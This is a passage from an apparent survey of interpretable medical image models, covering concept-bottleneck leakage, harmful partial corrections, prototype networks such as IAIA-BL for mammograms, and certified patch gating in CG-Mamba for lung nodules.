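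The knee result is a favourable case because radiologists use these same ten findings to assign the grade. The six nodule attributes do not define lung cancer in this way. Doctors determine whether a nodule is malignant by biopsy, and two nodules with identical attributes can have different results. We should therefore not expect a nodule bottleneck to preserve accuracy as well as the knee model does.

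To simulate a clinician's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the recorded ones in a fixed order. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. No radiologist used the model in the experiment, and Koh and colleagues say a firm conclusion would require studies with people.

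The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and the best of the three after all ten, as expected, since its head had trained on true findings. But giving the true findings to a joint model with λ set to only 0.01 slightly increased its error. The joint model's head evidently relied on something in the concept scores other than the findings they were named after.

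Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the ten concepts from the standard network after training. Their best attempt had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which learns its own concepts instead of using a list from experts, did no better than the standard one.

### A score that means more than its name

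This extra content is called leakage. Suppose 200 nodules all have real spikes, and half of them are cancers. Knowing that a nodule is spiculated then doesn't help predict whether it is cancer. But suppose the network gives a spiculation score of 0.69 to 90 of the cancers and 10 of the harmless nodules, and 0.61 to all the others. An evaluator who counts any score above 0.5 as "spiculated" would find the concept 100% accurate. Yet a nodule with a score of 0.69 has a 90% chance of being cancer, and one with 0.61 has a 10% chance. The difference might come from the scanner grain of a hospital that treats many cancers. A head flexible enough to separate the two scores can use that grain to predict cancer, while the printout lists spikes as the reason.

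The radiologist cannot sensibly correct such a score. If she confirms the spikes by replacing 0.61 with 1.00, she erases the extra information hidden in the score, and the predicted risk may change even though she and the model agreed about the finding.

The definitions of leakage use mutual information, written *I*(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let *c*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ its predicted value and *y* the label.

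- Task leakage means that the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does: *I*(ĉᵢ; *y*) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*).
- Inter-concept leakage means that the predicted concept carries more information about another concept than the true one does: *I*(ĉᵢ; *c*ⱼ) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ).

In the example, the true finding provides 0 bits of information about cancer, while the score provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether cancer is present. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a slightly different definition, the information that the exact score adds once the yes-or-no version of the concept is known. In this example, that is also 0.53 bits.

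The gap between 0.61 and 0.69 could also reflect inter-concept leakage. If the network gave spiculated nodules a spiculation score of 0.69 when their border was also lobulated and 0.61 when it was not, the head could infer lobulation from the spiculation score. A radiologist who corrected the lobulation score would leave that information in the spiculation score.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) turned these definitions into scores between 0 and 1 and showed why accuracy is not enough to detect leakage. In one comparison on synthetic data, two models predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the labels correctly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other ended up 30 percentage points below what its head could have achieved if trained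 on true concepts.

They also tested one medical dataset, HAM10K, which contains close-up images of skin lesions with 18 concepts describing their appearance and a label of benign or malignant. Across models, their task leakage score had a correlation of 0.49 with the accuracy lost under full correction, the weakest of the eight correlations they report. An older leakage measure did not correlate with that loss (−0.06). For skin images, the new score is therefore a better but still fairly rough indicator of how much accuracy a model will lose.

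Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the tissue, such as the tumour's grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other organs. If the image contains possible signs of spread, joint training may encode them in the score for tumour grade. An oncologist who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's hidden estimate of spread as well.

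One remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. With unrounded scores, the model reached high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. Rounding lowered accuracy to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

Parisini and colleagues regard a model with rounded scores and independent training as free of leakage by construction, and the leakage they measured in such a model stayed close to zero. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), however, suggests that leakage may be a problem for black-box concept predictors whatever form the scores take. This caution seems right, because a rounded score can still carry other information through its mistakes, for instance if the network marks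 large, smooth nodules as spiculated.

High concept accuracy does not rule this out either. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same knee X-rays and birds and examined heat maps of concept predictors. It found that an accurate predictor did not necessarily rely only on its concept's features.

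### Training a model not to leak

More recent attempts to control leakage have mostly been tested on birds, animals, news articles and synthetic data, so applying their results to scans is an extrapolation. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) try to keep the accuracy of joint training while removing the leakage it encourages. Their model, f-CBM, is trained with an added penalty for each concept. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimated amount of information the predicted score carries about the label and the amount the true concept carries.

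The f-CBM also uses a different head, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, with a curve for each predicted concept. If a head can only multiply scores by weights and the real relationship is curved, training tends to distort the scores to compensate. In separate tests on news articles, the curves cut the concept error from 0.220 to 0.107. The penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

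The table shows results for the smaller of two base networks, on news articles with pictures and on 15 of the 200 bird species. Label-free and CT-CBM are earlier designs that use joint training.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: task leakage | Birds: accuracy | Birds: task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
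| Label-free | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news dataset, f-CBM nearly eliminates leakage while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. It was also the only model in the comparison whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts, while CT-CBM got worse. On the bird dataset, f-CBM is more accurate than the other bottleneck models but remains 12 points below the network without a bottleneck. Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM leaks less than its competitors on every dataset and with both base networks, but for the larger network on birds they report leakage of 0.045 for f-CBM and 0.025 for the independent bottleneck.

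The concept labels are another limitation. For the news data, a language model proposed the concepts, and other networks scored each article and picture by how similar it was to the concept's name. Low leakage therefore means that f-CBM's scores agree with those networks' scores, but a hospital would need to know whether they agree with a radiologist's.

### Concepts added to a finished network

Because expert labels are expensive, developers often start from an already trained network. They freeze it, learn a mapping from its internal features to concept scores, and train a new head on those scores. The result is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it makes the decisions itself and bases them on the scores, but this doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

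*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models can reach competitive accuracy with meaningless concepts. Suppose a network represents each image with 500 numbers that vary along only 50 independent directions. Sixty random mixtures of those numbers are almost certainly enough to reconstruct all 500. A classification head can then undo the mixing and classify the image just as the original network did. Naming the sixty mixtures after clinical findings would not change the accuracy.

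Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways the conversion can go wrong even when developers train it on real concepts. One is that the model learns the concepts from a different collection of images than the one it is used on, and the same finding may look different in each. They suggest checking for this by training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The better the classifier does, the less one should trust the concepts on the new images. In a hospital, this check could compare the scans used to train a model to recognize "spiculation" with the scans it now has to read.

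The other is to let a vision-language model supply the concept labels. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but consistent ones do not. If the labels always mark "sky" and "clouds" together, for example, a model trained on them cannot learn to separate the two. These problems can occur without any leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their methods on birds, everyday objects and synthetic images, but not on medical images.

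### Incomplete lists and side channels

In the models discussed so far, the concept scores are the only route to the decision, and the doubt is about what they mean. Developers sometimes add a second route, called a side channel, usually because the list of concepts is incomplete. The six nodule attributes, for instance, leave out size and calcification, so a model confined to them lacks that information unless it leaks into the scores. With a side channel, the head also receives unnamed features taken directly from the image. The decision becomes *f*(ĉ, *z*), where *z* stands for those features, and there is no longer a guarantee that it depends on the image only through the concepts.

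Espinosa Zarlenga counts both leaky scores and side channels as leakage and argues that models often need some of it. When he reduced the 112 bird attributes to 22, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.61% of the birds correctly, while a model that added 500 unnamed units to the same 22 concepts identified 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.90% and 93.65%.

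A model with such a large side channel would normally learn to ignore corrections. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the model to predict well after someone had set all the concepts to their true values. Its accuracy then rose with corrections. He calls leakage benign if the unnamed part of the model supplies what the concepts lack, while each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction changes.

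To compare what the two heads relied on, he also listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values (4.45). Without the extra training objective, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the more accurate model uses the concepts much as the leak-free one does, and sees little reason to prefer the leak-free one.

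The argument about accuracy is persuasive, but the one about explanation is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. But the 22 attributes fully explain why the leak-free model gave its answer, even a wrong one, which is what faithfulness requires, although they cannot explain which species a bird belongs to. They explain only part of the other model's answer. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how large a part, because 500 small weights can add up to a lot.

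*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, but considers inter-concept leakage always undesirable.

Developers can make a side channel visible to clinicians, which is an advantage over a leaky score. If the head only adds up its inputs, the printout can include a line for all the unnamed information. If that line reads +1.20 for the nodule above, the total rises from 1.45 to 2.65 and the risk from 81% to 93%, and the radiologist can see that the named findings do not account for the increase. When a spiculation score also contains scanner grain, the printout cannot list the grain's contribution separately.

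But her correction becomes less reliable. When she removes the false spikes, the total falls to 0.25 and the risk to 56%. If the unnamed features had also responded to the blood vessel, part of the mistake is still in the result. Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that nobody can cleanly correct a single concept in a model with a side channel, because the side channel may also contain information about that concept.

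### Corrections that make the answer worse

Even an accurate correction can make the prediction worse. Suppose the concept predictor regularly mistakes passing vessels for spikes, and the head has learned to compensate by subtracting 2.40 whenever the unnamed features indicate a vessel. Before any correction, the nodule's total is 1.45 − 2.40 = −0.95, which gives the correct risk of 28%. The radiologist then changes the spiculation score to 0.10. The concepts alone now give a total of −0.95, but the head still subtracts 2.40. The risk drops to 3% because she has removed only one of two errors that had cancelled each other out.

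Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that this kind of harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes as close as one likes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author of the paper. They also point out that his training objective covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, while a busy user will usually correct only a few.

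To measure the harm, they drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes each and trained three models with side channels on every list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded the average prediction loss after each correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Lists that left out more of the relevant information tended to produce more harm.

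Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increased the loss. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining increases are very small when averaged over all the test images, but the increase for one image, or for one patient in a hospital, could still be large. Partial corrections are not always harmful. In the knee experiment, correcting two concepts helped considerably, though that model had no side channel and its concepts covered the grade well.

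*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cause more directly by letting a correction change the unnamed features as well. The model learns how the concepts and the unnamed features vary together, as a joint normal distribution. When a user corrects a concept, the model recalculates the unnamed features that are statistically related to it. In the nodule example, lowering the spiculation score could also shrink the −2.40 that compensated for it, if the two usually went together in the training data.

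They tested the design on photographs of birds and of 50 kinds of animal, using both full and shortened concept lists. The shortened lists had 22 of 112 concepts for the birds and 9 of 85 for the animals. They report that with the shortened lists, the design was more accurate than competing models and corrections still worked. The recalculation relies on correlations in the training data, which may not hold for an unusual patient. The features it changes still have no names that a radiologist could check.

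## Image models that show which regions or past cases they used

A concept bottleneck model can give a nodule a spiculation score of 0.90 without showing where on the scan the spikes are. Developers often add a heat map made by a separate method, but these maps are unreliable. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such methods on six vision-language models. They kept only chest X-rays where the model's answer reversed when a finding was edited out of the region experts had marked, but not when the rest of the image was edited. They therefore knew which region each answer depended on, and none of the methods found it reliably. When the models answered without written reasoning, one method overlapped most with the correct regions on two of the three X-ray collections, apparently because it highlighted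 nearly the whole image.

Two kinds of image model use the locations they show to compute their decisions. A prototype network compares parts of the image with parts of past cases and bases its decision on how well they match. A select-then-predict model picks some regions and bases its decision on those alone.

### How a prototype network adds up its matches

Most prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 and tested on photographs of birds. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, describe how it works:

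1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers describing roughly one region.
2. The model compares every vector in the grid with every prototype, a stored vector that comes from a patch of a training image.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies these similarities by a weight for each possible answer and adds them up. The answer with the highest total wins.

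The similarity depends on the squared distance *d* between the two vectors:

similarity = log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε))

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 9 gives 0.11, so only close matches count for much.

Training moves the vectors of each class towards that class's prototypes and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training image, so the model can display the prototype as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

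The decision depends on the image only through these similarities, just as the risk on a points card depends only on the points. But the screen usually shows only the few best matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins to show how displaying only those matches can mislead.

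| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Total score | | 47 | 115 |

The network classifies the picture as "royal", and if it displays only its best match, the beak is the whole explanation. In another picture, the beak might again score 8 while the two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7. The totals would then be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network would classify the picture as "emperor" but still display the beak as its explanation.

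Soria and colleagues keep adding prototypes to the explanation until the remaining ones could not change the answer. In the penguin example, two are enough. If the neck patch is the second-best match with a score of 3, the other three must score between 0 and 3, and even the least favourable combination leaves royal ahead by 95 to 81. The method can also use geometry, because a patch close to one prototype must be far from any prototype that is far from that one. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends this to newer networks that measure similarity in other ways, such as by the angle between vectors. These guarantees cover which matches were sufficient for the decision, but not whether a match means what it appears to mean.

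### IAIA-BL and breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms. The model classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiky), then estimates the risk of cancer from the three margin scores alone.

The dataset began with 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University. Excluding 579 masses with obscured margins, which usually call for more imaging, and 41 of a rare type left 516 images, of which 78 served as the test set. Biopsy or other tissue examination determined which masses were malignant, unlike in LIDC-IDRI, where most malignancy labels are radiologists' opinions.

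Barnett and colleagues first tried an unmodified ProtoPNet. It was accurate on validation images but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. During further training, the team penalized a prototype if it matched anything outside the marked area, or anything at all in an image with a different margin type. For images without these marks, they penalized matches outside the lesion. They also averaged each prototype's nine best matches among the 196 grid positions, instead of using only the best one.

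The finished model has 11 prototypes. It converts its margin scores into a risk with a formula short enough to print:

*y* = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(*y* − 155)/100))

Raising the spiculated score by 10 multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8, and raising the circumscribed score by 10 divides them by about 5. Barnett and colleagues fitted this formula only after the margin classifier had finished training, which avoids the leakage that joint training makes more likely.

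The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary image network. The middle rows give the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fell in the right place. For VGG-16, two post-hoc methods produced the highlighting.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% and 53% |
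| Highlighted pixels on the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% and 24% |
| Malignancy (AUC) | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |

The radiologists' marks clearly helped keep the matches on the lesion, but more than half of the highlighted pixels were still outside the part of the margin the radiologist considered relevant. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) is designed to capture finer detail with prototypes at several scales.

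IAIA-BL's margin labels agreed with the annotating radiologist's at a kappa of 0.74, higher than the 0.48 to 0.65 that earlier studies found between radiologists. But the same radiologist labelled both the training and test images, so the model may have learned one person's habits.

The Duke radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91 for malignancy. They had more information than the model, although they worked on ordinary monitors and do not normally estimate such probabilities. The model's AUC of 0.84 has a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.94 because there were so few test images, so the comparison with VGG-16 is inconclusive. Barnett and colleagues also note that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with a risk above 2%. Changing the estimate from 95% to 5% would not alter that decision, so they argue that a radiologist needs to see the reasons as well as the number.

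### When the match is not visible to the eye

When a model displays a spiculated border beside a stored one, it has compared two vectors produced by a network that is no easier to interpret than any other. A radiologist who sees the pair will assume that the model matched the spikes, but the vectors may be similar for another reason. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that the display explains the decision only if the patches that the network scores as similar are the same ones that look similar to a person. The paper uses bird photographs to show that either kind of similarity can occur without the other.

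In one experiment, researchers took correctly classified photographs and added noise too faint to see. A prototype of a bird's head, which had matched the head in the photograph, now matched the stomach even more strongly, though the network still named the right species. On 200 test photographs, they could move at least one of the five best matches to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of cases with one image network and 93.0% with another.

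Such noise does not arise by accident, so their other experiment is more relevant to hospitals. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The trained network matched compressed test photographs to sensible prototypes. When the researchers supplied the uncompressed originals instead, the similarities dropped sharply, and accuracy across the test set fell from about 80% to between 45% and 50%. The network had been relying on the compression, but its explanations had shown only pieces of birds. Scanner grain could have the same effect. The display would show two spiculated borders, and the radiologist could not see that the grain had produced the match.

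*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a more extreme case, a bird classifier that reached 85% accuracy with patches of cars as its prototypes.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested two remedies. After training on deliberately disturbed images, they could move a match only 34% and 27% of the time, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training photographs of every species worked better. Accuracy was about 75% on compressed and 76% on original photographs, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely. This second remedy is easy to apply, but a hospital can use it only against a disturbance it already knows about.

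Later work has mostly tried to improve the prototypes. PIP-Net learns to describe two altered versions of the same image similarly, so its prototypes depend less on superficial changes. Other designs show several patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN shows how much colour contributed. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that mix different things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Splitting ten of them raised their average purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same body part, from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

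Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, make bad prototypes easier to remove. Removing one normally requires slow retraining that may not fix the problem. Their method finds many equally accurate prototype networks at once, so a user who rejects a prototype can switch immediately to a network that doesn't use it.

These repairs help when a person can see that a prototype is bad, but they help much less when it looks right and responds to something the person can't see. For example, a prototype that always selects spiculated borders would have perfect purity even if it responded to the grain in those patches. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the gap between the network's measure of similarity and a person's judgment of it remains unresolved. They also report that prototype networks for medical images often fail to capture the relevant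 region, and that the displayed patch may not line up with the part of the image that produced the match.

### Closing off part of a CT scan

Select-then-predict models do not compare an image with past cases. The claim for these models is more limited, that the decision used only certain regions. Researchers first developed them for text, where one part of the model selects words and another computes the answer from those words alone. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, apply the idea to the lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI. Their model, CG-Mamba, is a concept bottleneck that uses the six nodule attributes and takes one CT slice per nodule as input.

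CG-Mamba divides a small square around the nodule into 64 patches and turns each into a vector. From each vector it computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the patch's contribution. On new scans, about two-thirds of the gates are exactly 0, so those patches contribute nothing.

The gate has to act in the right place. Mamba, the type of network that CG-Mamba uses, goes through the patches in order and updates a running summary after each one. A quantity called the step size controls how much each patch changes the summary, and researchers have often assumed that a patch with a step size of 0 has no influence. Parveen and Zia started from this assumption and found that it was wrong. Before each update, the network blends every patch with the three before it:

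blend at patch 18 = *w*₀*c*₁₈ + *w*₁*c*₁₇ + *w*₂*c*₁₆ + *w*₃*c*₁₅

*c* is a patch's content and the *w*'s are learned weights. Setting the step size to 0 at patch 17 doesn't fully remove that patch, because the blending has already put some of its content into patch 18. CG-Mamba therefore multiplies the content by the gate before the blending. If the gate for patch 17 is 0, *c*₁₇ is 0 whatever the patch shows, and the running summary contains nothing from it.

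Each patch's content also passes directly to the output at its position. CG-Mamba blocks this last route by giving closed patches a weight of 0 when it averages the outputs to compute the six attribute scores. For a given set of gates, the contents of closed patches therefore cannot affect the attribute scores or the malignancy score.

A proof like this fails if it leaves out a route, so Parveen and Zia also tested it on 15 trained models. They held the gates fixed, replaced the content of the closed patches with strong noise or with air, and recorded the largest change in the model's outputs. They then repeated the test with different gates removed. The table gives the changes on the log-odds scale.

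| Where the gates act | Largest change in an attribute | Largest change in malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere except the step size | 0 | 0 |
| Only before blending and in the average | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere except before blending | 5.44 | 5.02 |
| Only before blending | 5.98 | 4.14 |
| Nowhere | 6.69 | 5.40 |

Four other versions that met the conditions also gave a change of 0 in every model. Where the conditions failed, the largest changes ranged from 4.1 to 6.7. Even a change of 4.14 is enough to move a malignancy risk from 50% to 98%.

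Closing the patches did not reduce accuracy. On 764 nodules, CG-Mamba had an AUC of 0.8425, against 0.8428 for the same kind of bottleneck without gates. However, CG-Mamba, unlike the other model, received outlines of the nodules for half of the training patients, and without them its AUC was only 0.8041. An ordinary image network with neither gates nor a bottleneck reached 0.9079, so a hospital would still give up some accuracy by choosing CG-Mamba. Its attribute scores also correlated less closely with the radiologists' ratings (0.40) than those of a bottleneck built on that ordinary network (0.51). All of these figures come from cross-validation on one public collection.

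### What the open patches do not explain

The proof holds only while the gates stay fixed. In normal use, the model computes each gate from the patch itself, so it has to process a patch before closing it. In an earlier version trained without nodule outlines, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air in 213 validation images and let the model recompute its gates. All the closed patches opened again, and the attribute scores changed by an average of 0.445 on the log-odds scale. The guarantee is therefore that a closed patch's content can affect the answer only by making the gate close.

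They also checked whether the maps of open patches reflect what the model has learned about cancer. They retrained CG-Mamba after shuffling the attribute and malignancy labels among the training nodules, but kept the real outlines. The retrained model could no longer predict malignancy, with an average AUC of 0.480. Yet its gate maps had a correlation of 0.993 with those of a properly trained model, about the same as the 0.992 between two properly trained models. The separate maps for spiculation, lobulation and the other attributes were also about as similar as those of two properly trained models. The maps evidently show where the nodule is, which the model learned from the outlines, and hardly anything specific to each attribute.

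The shuffled model's malignancy scores were no better than guesses, but the proof still held exactly because the scores depended only on the open patches. Proving that a model ignored the rest of the scan therefore doesn't establish that it made good use of the open patches.

The open patches help to predict malignancy. Parveen and Zia moved the nodule away from the centre of the image so that a model could not find it by looking in the middle. They then removed the gates' 16 highest-ranked patches and retrained a separate classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.666, while removing 16 random patches lowered it only to 0.823. But Rudin's objection to heat maps still applies, because the map would look the same whether CG-Mamba had used the nodule's spikes or grain from the scanner.

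Parveen and Zia suggest using a post-hoc method to rank the open patches. On their model, three such methods were better than the gates at identifying the patches that most affected the output. The three methods also gave closed patches no importance, as the proof requires. Such a ranking could direct the radiologist to one edge of the nodule, but she would still have to guess what the model had responded to there.

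She can draw a firmer conclusion about the closed patches. Suppose she thinks a nodule is suspicious because it pulls on the lining of the lung, and the patches showing this are closed. That sign can affect the model's score only by having caused the gates to close, so she has a specific reason to give her own reading more weight.

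## Networks that output a diagnosis and an explanation side by side

A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis only from the named findings. Other medical networks derive the diagnosis and the findings in parallel from the same internal features. This can avoid the bottleneck's loss of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis depends on the findings. Elton used two such networks as the worked example for his self-explaining AI and suggested ways to check whether the findings are related to the diagnosis.

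### Elton's case against readable networks

Elton doubts that readable models will replace complex networks in general, mainly because of how networks generalise. Researchers showed that large image networks can memorise their training sets, even when the labels are random. Yet large networks also do well on new images. In a pattern called double descent, a network's error on new cases typically falls as the network grows, rises as it starts to fit noise in the training data, then falls again after it is large enough to fit every training case.

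In Elton's view, double descent indicates that networks work by local interpolation, meaning that the answer for a new case blends the answers for similar training cases. He borrows an illustration from Hasson and colleagues, in which a flexible model fits noisy points along a parabola by passing smoothly from each point to the next, using only nearby points. The model does not learn that *y* grows with the square of *x*, so it cannot continue the curve past the last point. If the parabola turned into a sine wave halfway along, the model would fit that equally well.

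If a nodule network works this way, the rule "spiculated nodules score high" may match most of its answers without describing how it reached them. Elton suspects something similar in his own work on CT scans. A radiologist finds the L1 vertebra by scanning down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and taking the next one. His team's networks also found L1 but tended to be brittle, so he thinks they may have relied on something like a bright object just above the kidneys instead.

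He also cites the Rashomon effect, and suggests that even a single network may use different mechanisms for different patients. He doubts that post-hoc methods can recover the mechanism. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed the parts of images that heat maps had marked as important and retrained the network. The parts marked by conventional heat maps mattered no more than parts chosen at random.

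### How much of the case holds up

Double descent is a poor argument that neural networks are unreadable, because readable models show it too. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with a linear model and traces its discovery to at least 1989. The 2019 paper that popularized it had already found it in random forests. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also notes that researchers have studied it in linear settings. Elton says it seems to be universal in machine learning, which undercuts his use of it to show something special about networks.

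A model flexible enough to fit anything can also learn a general trend. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but if the points lie on a straight line, training produces that line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. He argues that large networks are similarly biased toward simple solutions. As evidence that they learn general regularities, he cites vision transformers, image networks whose design does not require them to treat a shifted object like the original. After training, they can do so more consistently than networks designed for the purpose.

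Wilson expresses this preference in a formula. For an error measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of training cases and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained model. A large network can therefore come with a good guarantee if it compresses well.

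Two of Elton's worries still apply. A model can be simple in the sense of having a small *K* and still be unreadable, as with a network that compresses to one megabyte but that no clinician could read. The formula also applies only if new patients come from the same population as the training patients, so it doesn't cover a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease.

Researchers have to look inside a medical network to tell whether it contains recognisable findings. Koh and colleagues had difficulty recovering arthritis findings from an ordinary knee X-ray network, which supports Elton to some extent, though a better method might have found more. The Rashomon effect is another reason to look inside, and it does not show that the mechanism is impossible to describe.

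### Shen's nodule network

The older of Elton's two examples comes from *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018). The network takes a 40 mm cube of the CT scan centred on the nodule. Shared layers turn the cube into features, and five branches use those features to predict calcification, margin, texture, subtlety and sphericity, each as one of two labels. Shen and colleagues left out spiculation and lobulation because the ratings for them in LIDC-IDRI were inconsistent.

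The table compares the network's results with the score a program would get by always giving the more common label. That score, in the middle column, is calculated from the label counts in the paper.

| Finding | Network's accuracy | Always the commoner label | Network's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| Texture | 83.4% | 87.8% | 0.850 |
| Margin | 72.5% | 61.4% | 0.776 |
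| Subtlety | 71.9% | 63.1% | 0.803 |
| Sphericity | 55.2% | 54.2% | 0.568 |

Accuracy for texture is lower than always guessing the same label would give, partly because training gave extra weight to the rarer label, so AUC is a fairer measure for texture. The sphericity predictions are poor on both measures, so a radiologist who reads "round" on the printout learns very little about the nodule's shape, whatever role sphericity plays in the diagnosis.

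In Shen and colleagues' network, the malignancy branch receives the shared features and also the contents of a hidden layer inside each attribute branch, through what they call jump connections. Elton's description of the diagnosis and attribute branches of both networks as connected near the base is therefore not quite right for this one. The attribute branches can influence the diagnosis, but the jump connections start before the displayed attribute scores are computed, so correcting "sharp margin" to "poorly defined" on the screen would not change the malignancy score. Training could also have left the weights on those connections close to zero.

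Shen and colleagues trained the same network without the attribute branches. The full network had a higher AUC (0.856 versus 0.847) and was ahead in all four test groups. This small gain suggests that learning the findings helped, but it does not establish that the trained network uses them in its diagnosis. The extra training task may just have improved the shared features, and the full network also had more parameters.

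Individual cases do not settle the question either. The network correctly called one nodule benign but got four of its five findings wrong. For another nodule, labelled benign, it got all five findings right but predicted malignancy. Both errors could also occur in a true bottleneck, the first by luck and the second because five findings do not determine malignancy. Even so, a radiologist reading the first case would see a correct diagnosis with a mostly false explanation.

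### LaLonde's two nodule networks

LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding High-Level Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, tried both designs with capsule networks, in which small groups of units output a vector instead of a single number. X-Caps computes malignancy from the six attribute scores alone, so it is a concept bottleneck. DX-Caps predicts the attributes and malignancy on separate branches.

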